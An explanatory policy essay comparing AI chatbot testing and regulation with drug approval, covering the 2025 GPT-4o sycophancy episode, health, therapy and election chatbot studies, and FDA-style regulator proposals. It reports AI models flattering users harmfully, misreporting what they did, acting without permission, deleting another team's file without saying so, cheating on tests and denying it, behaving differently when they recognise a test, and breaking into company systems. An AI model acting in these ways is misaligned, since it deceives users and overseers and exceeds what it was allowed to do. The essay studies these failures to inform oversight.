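| Dangerous abilities | Set the model tasks in biology, hacking and AI research |
| Refusals | Send harmful requests, and harmless ones that look similar, and count mistakes in both directions |
| Self-harm and child safety | Try single questions and longer conversations, and check the replies against the company's rules |
| Alignment | Look for deception, sabotage and help with misuse |

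The tests in the third row come closest to consumer-safety tests. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from one of its own tests, which used more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. There is no outside standard for whether 91% is good enough.

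Outside testers such as AISI examine some models before release, but the developer decides whether to release them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the company's safety policy judged whether Opus 4.6 had adequate safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them.

### The flattering update of April 2025

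On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

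OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the mistake. In part of a model's training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users.

For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

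The update then went through the company's usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "slightly" off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
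| Sycophancy test | | None existed |

The testers who had doubts did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The update had good scores, but a few experienced testers found it odd. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was very unlikely to catch the model's flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered. A thumbs-up was a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for the outcome that matters, like a blood measurement in a drug trial. OpenAI had used these ratings both to train the model and to help judge the result, so the same error affected both steps. A larger trial with the same measurement would probably have increased confidence in a bad product.

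OpenAI monitored how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The withdrawal was far quicker than most drug recalls, but OpenAI relied on public use to reveal the problem.

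### GPT-6.1 Astra

Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI measured deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. Afterwards, it promised to hold back a model over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if other measurements looked good.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to launch the model in October, inside ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The company confirmed to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always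 honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This is good evidence that a test can stop a launch even when the product is more capable than the one it would replace. But OpenAI had extra reason to be cautious, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July and a second embarrassment would have been damaging. After the break-in, it had paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten security. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could legally have lowered it, and another developer with the same results could have gone ahead.

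### Good doctors, poor advice

A model can also pass a test legitimately and still not help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 British adults doctor-written descriptions of medical situations and asked them to imagine being the patient. Each person had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

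The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the three models.

| | Models alone | People using the models | People using their usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | About 47% |
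| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same as chatbot users |

On their own, the models identified the likely illness in almost every case, yet people who consulted them were less likely to name it than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Some users left out important symptoms. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but alongside wrong ones, and users did not reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

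For the man with chest pain, a model's score on medical questions measures only how well it does once somebody has worked out which facts are important, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The researchers also replaced the human users with AI-simulated patients, which would be much cheaper. The simulated patients did better than the real people and did not predict their results well.

The participants were not ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more carefully than they did, or less carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. Both are reasons to repeat the experiment with current products, because a higher score for a new model tested alone would not show whether the gap had closed.

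Tests with users sometimes produce good results. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes randomised experiments with about 2,900 people in Britain. People who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet. Perhaps political questions are easier to put to a chatbot than symptoms are, since a voter can just ask what a policy does.

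### Randomised trials of chatbots

Chatbots can be tested in trials like those used for drugs. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports the first such trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The researchers tested Therabot, built by a team at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

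Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among the depressed people who used Therabot, and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% among those with an anxiety disorder. Both groups improved more than the people on the waiting list. Torous called this kind of comparison only a "useful starting point".

The trial was also too small to establish safety. Even if none of the 106 users had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate could still have been about 1 in 35. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The result therefore applies to Therabot with professionals watching, which is a different treatment from Therabot sold without them.

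*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, may be the most relevant trial for someone like a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly varied whether they used voice or text and what they talked about. People who spent longer with it tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial also could not show whether participants would have been better off without it.

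Newer experiments have focused on voters. Macdonald (2026) describes three, led by Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto, in which researchers invited nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 to discuss their priorities with a chatbot that gives voting advice, and found large effects on knowledge. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which users of a chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and reported a stronger intention to vote. Users' trust is a poor measure of accuracy, as the sycophancy episode showed. But researchers have now repeatedly recruited thousands of people for such experiments, so difficulty is not a convincing reason for a large developer to avoid them.

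### Seven chatbots before an election

General chatbots made errors even on questions with definite answers before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the American broadcaster NPR. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

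The choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude answered about a third of the voting questions wrongly or with old information, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the connection meant for software developers (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The objection is fair, since voters use the finished product rather than the bare model, but the nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results from Claude's website. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

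An answer can also be accurate but incomplete. In an August 2026 test by the group States United, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop. Part of the difficulty is that election rules differ across all 50 states, as States United's *AI and Elections* notes. The rules also change between elections, so a chatbot that passed a voting test in March could be wrong by October even if nobody changed it.

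These failures were common enough that any developer could have found them in an afternoon. If a chatbot gets a third of such questions wrong, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of answering 20 in a row correctly. No law required developers to check for these failures.

### Agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, can fail by cheating. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. In one test, the testers give each of 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and count how often the agent takes a forbidden or self-defeating shortcut. They repeat each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished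 without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences among the top models are uncertain. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

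OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that included acting without permission. Gray Swan counts crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating, so the score of 0.8% is some outside evidence that the delay produced a better product. Gray Swan's test does not cover everything that worried OpenAI, such as whether the model is honest in ordinary conversations.

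Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has a reason not to offend them. It publishes its results and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. TechCrunch asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others for comment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, includes no replies.

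The tracker also covers some failures that matter more to someone using a chatbot at home. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics. Outside testers now measure sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for in 2025.

### What 100,000 clean conversations prove

Tests can miss rare failures for the same reason that myocarditis did not show up in the Covid-19 vaccine trial. If a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and the chatbot never encourages suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three.

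ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had held only one conversation a week, there would have been about 71 million conversations a day, and a failure rate of 1 in 33,000 would have meant more than 2,100 failures a day. To be reasonably sure of fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need to run about 214 million test conversations without a failure.

AI models can run and mark conversations cheaply, so testing on that scale is more practical than it would be for a vaccine. But accurate marking matters as much as the number of conversations. If the marking software detected only half of the dangerous replies, 100,000 apparently clean conversations would provide only as much evidence as 50,000 marked with perfect accuracy, and the highest plausible rate of dangerous replies would double to about 1 in 17,000.

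The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they usually are not. Testers concentrate on difficult subjects, which should make the real rate lower than the test suggests. But if a chatbot becomes dangerous only after 100 messages, three-message test conversations will not reveal the danger, however many are run.

### Models that recognise a test

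Unlike drugs, AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. In AI models, it can happen without anyone having programmed it, because artificial scenarios often look artificial.

A safety test can be almost useless if the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deception in AI models, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It found no severe problems. However, the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model after its own alignment tests.

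Training may teach a model to satisfy its graders instead of its users. Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what its graders rewarded and found that its behaviour followed those beliefs more closely as training went on, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks that summer, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

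The Claude models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 made the opposite mistake, taking the companies for simulations. A model that behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake is also dangerous, so developers cannot solve the problem just by making tests more obvious.

### When the product changes after the test

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update to a product that had been on sale for almost a year. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in that time. It expected this one to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. Even a careful test of ChatGPT on 23 April 2025 would have been out of date two days later.

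A company can change a product even faster by rewriting its instructions, as OpenAI did that Sunday night to limit the damage. But new instructions can also cause harm. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. The company apologised and blamed new instructions, which had been active for 16 hours, rather than the underlying model.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much a test result can depend on a few sentences of instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess. It secretly used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When he added a definition saying that "your own ability" meant its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Five games without cheating are compatible with a true cheating rate as high as 45%, but the fall from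 20 out of 20 is too large to be luck. The result depended on the instructions as well as the model, and each company that builds an app on a model writes its own instructions.

Conversations also change the product's behaviour, because the model responds to everything said so far. The teddy bear Kumma became explicit only after several minutes. The deaths that led families to sue OpenAI and Character Technologies followed months of conversation, and few published tests last that long. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, even over longer interactions, but Gray Swan found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

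Users' complaints can reveal what the tests missed, as they did with GPT-4o. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI model sorted them, rating 121 as severe and labelling 328 as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the reports, and like doctors' reports of side effects, they cannot show how often such problems occur.

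## Could AI be approved the way medicines are?

An approval system like the one for medicines could work for AI products sold for one purpose, such as tutoring or companionship. It fits general chatbots less well, because they have no single use to test and their makers change them often. The last column of the table describes ordinary chatbots and companion apps in the United States and the EU.

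| | Medicines | Vaccines | Consumer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | One substance in a fixed form and dose | The product together with its factory and production process | None. The model, its instructions and its filters can each change |
| Intended use | The uses on the label | Preventing a named disease in named groups | Almost anything |
| Burden of proof | On the maker, before sale | On the maker, before sale, with less tolerance of harm | Mostly on the authority or the injured user, after release |
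| Trial design | Randomised trials, usually in patients | Larger randomised trials, mostly in healthy people | The developer's choice, usually test questions and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Change after approval | Major changes need the regulator's agreement | The same, including changes to production | The developer can change the product at any time |
| Surveillance | Makers must report side effects | The same, and American doctors must report certain reactions | Few duties to report ordinary harm |
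| Power to withdraw | Yes | Yes, and the regulator can hold back a single batch | In the EU, mainly for breaking the AI Act. In the US, only case by case |

### Proposals for a regulator like the FDA

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency that could set standards for algorithms, make companies disclose how their algorithms work, and require approval for the most dangerous ones. The agency would approve an algorithm for an intended use. For example, it might allow a self-driving system only on highways and punish a company that marketed it for city streets.

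One of Tutt's sample standards would require a self-driving car to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, a car would have to travel about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet it. The test is demanding but clear, because everyone agrees on what a fatal accident is and how often human drivers have them. A similar test of an AI companion would have no comparable figure for the company that friends provide to a lonely widow.

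Tutt argues mainly from history. Congress strengthened drug law after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, and he would rather create the agency before an algorithm hurts many people.

Later proposals disagree about what the agency should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends requiring approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build, and separate approval for products in high-risk areas. Developers would bear the burden of proof in both cases. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but argues that FDA-style review works best for finished products. It argues that testing a foundation model for every possible harm may be impossible, and that the methods regulators use for risks to the whole financial system may suit such models better.

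Whether approval should apply to the model or the finished product depends on the harm. A model that can break into company networks is dangerous in any app that lets users use that ability, so it makes sense to check the model. But whether a companion app makes a widow lonelier depends mostly on the finished product.

The AI Now Institute also criticizes AI policy for concentrating on harm and rarely requiring evidence of benefit. A regulator cannot say how many wrong answers are acceptable from a homework chatbot without knowing whether it helps pupils learn.

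In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether approval regulation would work for AI. They define it as the combination of a regulator's powers to require tests and to block a product because of the results. Each power strengthens the other. Drug companies follow the FDA's testing rules because they need its permission to sell, and they try to keep its trust because they will need permission for their next drug too.

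An approval system like the one for medicines needs a clearly defined product, companies the regulator can identify, harms testers can measure, and a way to notice unapproved products. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, although they don't rule out that it could. Their two greatest concerns are enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe. Both are smaller problems for consumer products, because a company can't secretly sell a companion app to a million people and bad medical advice is common enough to count.

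### The proposals of 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order Trump signed in June was voluntary. In July Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

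The heads of three leading AI companies were asking for more outside control than the White House wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their plans, which borrow from other regulators.

| Proposer | Borrowed from | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The US aviation regulator, the FAA | A federal agency could block a model from the start |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers | Voluntary review at first, possibly compulsory later |
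| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum would certify countries and companies |

OpenAI had published its own plan in June, eight days before Anthropic's. The evaluator it proposed could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, gives the most detail on how voluntary testing could become required approval. Developers would at first voluntarily share a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before entering the American market. The testing body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so developers could not train for them. Within days of his proposal, the administration was considering a similar body, according to Claims Journal's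 *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

These plans apply to the most powerful models, and Hassabis explicitly exempts the rest, so a talking toy built on a small model would need no review.

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, wants something broader, an approval system like the FDA's. Hinton said on a podcast in October that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, 2026). If he meant that AI companies should also spend that much, few could afford to release a chatbot.

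### A product with no single use

Unlike a drug, a general chatbot has no label that lists its uses. A regulator could approve uses instead of models. A company could then advertise its chatbot as a tutor only after showing that pupils learn from it.

A company can avoid this kind of review by claiming less for its product. A chatbot marketed for stress already avoids the FDA review that a chatbot for depression needs. Drug law has a similar gap, since doctors can prescribe a medicine for unapproved uses, but the doctor is then responsible for the decision.

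A regulator could narrow the gap by considering how people use a product, not only what its maker says about it. Companies have figures on this use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company that knows this cannot plausibly call those conversations an unforeseen use.

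Critics also point out that harm depends on the user, because a reply that comforts one person may endanger another. The same is true of medicines. Penicillin is safe for most people but can kill someone who is allergic to it. Regulators deal with this through age limits, warnings and prescriptions, and they rely on doctors and pharmacists to apply them. Insurers can also refuse to pay for a drug they think doesn't help.

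A chatbot user usually has no such protection. The maker would therefore have to do more before release, including trials with the people most at risk, such as teenagers and people with a history of psychosis. It would also need reliable age checks.

### Models that change every week

AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that certifying a system at one moment doesn't work if the system changes between measurements. Other companies can also retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which makes it hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new product.

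The seasonal flu vaccine is a partial precedent for approving a product that keeps changing. Manufacturers regularly replace its virus strains, and the FDA normally approves the new version without another trial of its effectiveness. It can do so because the production process stays the same and regulators understand what a new strain changes.

Nobody understands AI models well enough to predict how changes will combine. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. A developer would therefore have to retest the whole product after every change, including in long conversations. Software can do much of this testing overnight. A regulator could require trials with people only for bigger changes, such as a new personality or a version for children.

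### Harms that testers cannot yet measure

Drug reviewers know what kinds of harm to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. For frontier AI, nobody knows everything that could go wrong, let alone how likely each problem is. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to break a model's safeguards with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test for disasters they have already imagined.

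A common reply is that requiring approval would create the missing science. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, cited by the AI Now Institute, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies do test more when they must satisfy a regulator with stricter standards than their own. But the FDA also depended on advances made elsewhere, including in statistics and cancer research, so a law requiring companies to run tests would not guarantee that anyone invents good ones.

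Methods for testing many consumer harms already exist. Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots for therapy, medical advice and loneliness. The objection that testing is too immature for an approval system is stronger for catastrophic risks, which most of the 2026 proposals address, than for harms from AI tutors or companions.

### Cost, competition and independence

Large companies can afford lawyers, compliance staff and a delayed launch, so requiring approval may protect them from smaller rivals. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that tighter FDA rules had badly damaged research at small American drug companies, while the largest had gained sales because they faced less competition.

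The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements and more help for small companies with few users. That is sensible for a start-up with a thousand customers, but small companies also make many of the companion apps and toys that most need checking. Financial help is safer than an exemption, and the FDA can already waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. A public laboratory that ran standard tests for free would help a small AI company more than a fee waiver would.

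The regulator would need a much larger budget too. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of about £140 million and more than 1,000 staff when the institute made its proposal in 2023, whereas the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year. Industry fees could pay for an AI regulator, as they pay for much of the FDA's drug review. The AI Now Institute objects that such fees give companies influence over the agency that judges them. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore suggests using industry money for shared testing equipment but not for defining "safe".

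### Foreign software and free models

David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued in August that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States, because China would not accept the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Delay is a real drawback. However, China already requires public chatbots to pass an official check, although that check is largely about political content.

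An approval rule can also cover every product sold in a market, wherever it was developed. A Swiss drug company must satisfy the FDA before selling in the United States, and Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country. App stores and payment companies could help enforce such a rule, but a determined person could still use a foreign website.

Countries do not always compete by lowering their standards. Europe used to accept weaker evidence for medicines than the United States did, but later moved towards the American standard.

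Models with freely downloadable weights are harder to control, because no regulator can recall the copies. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require hosting platforms to restrict harmful models, which would at least slow their spread. For catastrophic risks, nothing fully solves this problem, and only a check before release could work. The problem is smaller for most consumers, because parents usually buy an app or a toy rather than download a model and run it themselves. Regulators could require the maker to get approval for the finished product.

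### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can err by letting through a harmful or useless product, or by delaying or rejecting a good one. Unless the tests improve, a stricter standard reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. People injured by a bad drug can complain and sue, while people who die waiting for a good one may never learn that it existed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year, but does not explain how the estimates were calculated.

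The best-known attempt to measure the cost of delay is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law required proof of effectiveness, and saw little sign that the drugs introduced afterward were better. He estimated that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. A later comparison with Britain found that research productivity fell in both countries but fell more in the United States, which suggests that the law was only part of the cause. Peltzman also inferred a drug's value from what people bought, which is unreliable if doctors cannot tell which drugs work. When the FDA reviewed older medicines under the new law, it found almost a third of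 about 3,400 products ineffective.

Economists got better evidence when drug reviews became faster. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The same year, Carpenter and two other researchers reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. These studies suggest that extra reviewers are worth the money but rushing them is risky.

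In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat examined how strict drug approval should be, using Bayesian decision analysis, a method that combines the probability of each error with the harm it would do. They compared the FDA's usual 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug with the chance they calculated would minimize overall harm to patients. This was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. For prostate cancer it was below 2%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

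Their result depends on how they valued each harm, but it is a good argument against a single pass mark for all AI. A chatbot for people who have no access to a doctor could reasonably have a lower pass mark than one that replaces a doctor's visit.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that one in ten new health chatbots is harmful. A harmful one causes 100 serious injuries a month until somebody notices and withdraws it, and a good one prevents 10 a month. A trial before release takes six months, catches 80% of the harmful chatbots and passes all the good ones.

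The regulator can let companies release chatbots at once or require the trial first. Each policy has an average cost per chatbot, measured against a perfect regulator that would release every good one immediately and block every harmful one. If *T* is the number of months before anyone notices the harm, the costs in serious injuries are:

release at once = 0.1 × 100 × *T* = 10*T*

trial first = (0.9 × 10 × 6) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 100 × *T*) = 54 + 2*T*

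The 54 represents injuries that good chatbots would have prevented during the trial. The 2*T* comes from harmful chatbots that pass it.

| Months until somebody notices | Release at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 56 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 78 |
| 24 | 240 | 102 |

The trial is worth its delay if harm would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 6.75 months. That threshold would be about five weeks if the trial lasted one month, and more than six years if only one chatbot in 100 were harmful.

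In the example, the better policy depends on how quickly harm is detected, and in reality that varies widely. OpenAI noticed the problem with its flattering update within days, whereas Vioxx was on sale for five years. A companion app that slowly made people lonelier would be more like Vioxx, because the harm would be easy to mistake for ordinary loneliness. The case for a trial before release is therefore stronger for companion apps than for features whose mistakes users can quickly spot.

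### Which parts could be borrowed

A government could adopt parts of drug regulation without approving every chatbot. Most of them would need new law.

| Part | New law needed in the US? | New law needed in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by claimed use | Yes, except for medical claims | Yes. The Commission could add some educational uses to the high-risk list, but makers would mostly assess themselves |
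| Staged release | Yes, to make it compulsory | Yes, to make it compulsory |
| Agreed change plans | Yes, outside medical devices | Yes, for ordinary chatbots |
| Compulsory harm reports | Yes, for a permanent duty | Yes, for most ordinary chatbots |
| Power to withdraw | Yes, for a general power | Yes, to withdraw a chatbot only because its advice is bad |

Even in medicine, some reforms would need legislation. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

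Approval by claimed use is the most promising part of the medicines model. A company would need permission to sell a product as a tutor for children, a companion or a source of medical advice, and would have to show that it worked for that purpose. General chatbots that made no such claims could stay on sale without approval. Opponents argue that requiring approval for chatbots would be an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a government ban on speech before it happens. A rule limited to commercial claims would be easier to defend in American courts, because American law already requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise.

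Staged release would copy the phases of a drug trial. A company might start with 2,000 adults and move on to 100,000 if nothing went wrong. By the rule of three, no serious harm in the first group would mean a true rate of at most about 1 in 670, and none in the second would mean at most about 1 in 33,000. Developers already release products gradually, but they could learn much more by choosing at random who gets access first, because the people still waiting would be a comparison group. They would have to measure outcomes such as loneliness or exam results rather than how much users liked the product.

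Staged release of AI should not rest on a promise to do the research later, because drug companies often break such promises. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An AI company would find it harder to ignore such a promise if its permission expired unless it delivered the results.

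The FDA lets makers of medical software agree in advance on the changes they plan to make. Similar plans would let a company make agreed updates to an approved AI tutor or companion without applying again. They would be useful only after a first approval, because each new version has to be compared with one that has already been tested.

Compulsory harm reports could start sooner because they don't require agreement on a pass mark. Companies would report deaths, serious injuries and psychiatric emergencies that users or families linked to a chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute would include near misses and suggests an ombudsman to collect complaints. The FTC could already demand such figures from selected companies, using orders like those it sent to seven chatbot makers in 2025. But these reports would have the same limits as reports of medicines' side effects, which agencies took decades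 to make comparable. Companies would also need to report how many people used each version so that researchers could calculate rates of harm.

The power to withdraw products would make the other parts enforceable. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's influence over a company drops sharply once a drug is on sale. Software is easier to recall in one respect, because a company can switch off an online product within hours, but users may object. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A regulator that withdrew a companion app would need a plan for the people who depended on it, much as doctors taper some drugs instead of stopping them at once.
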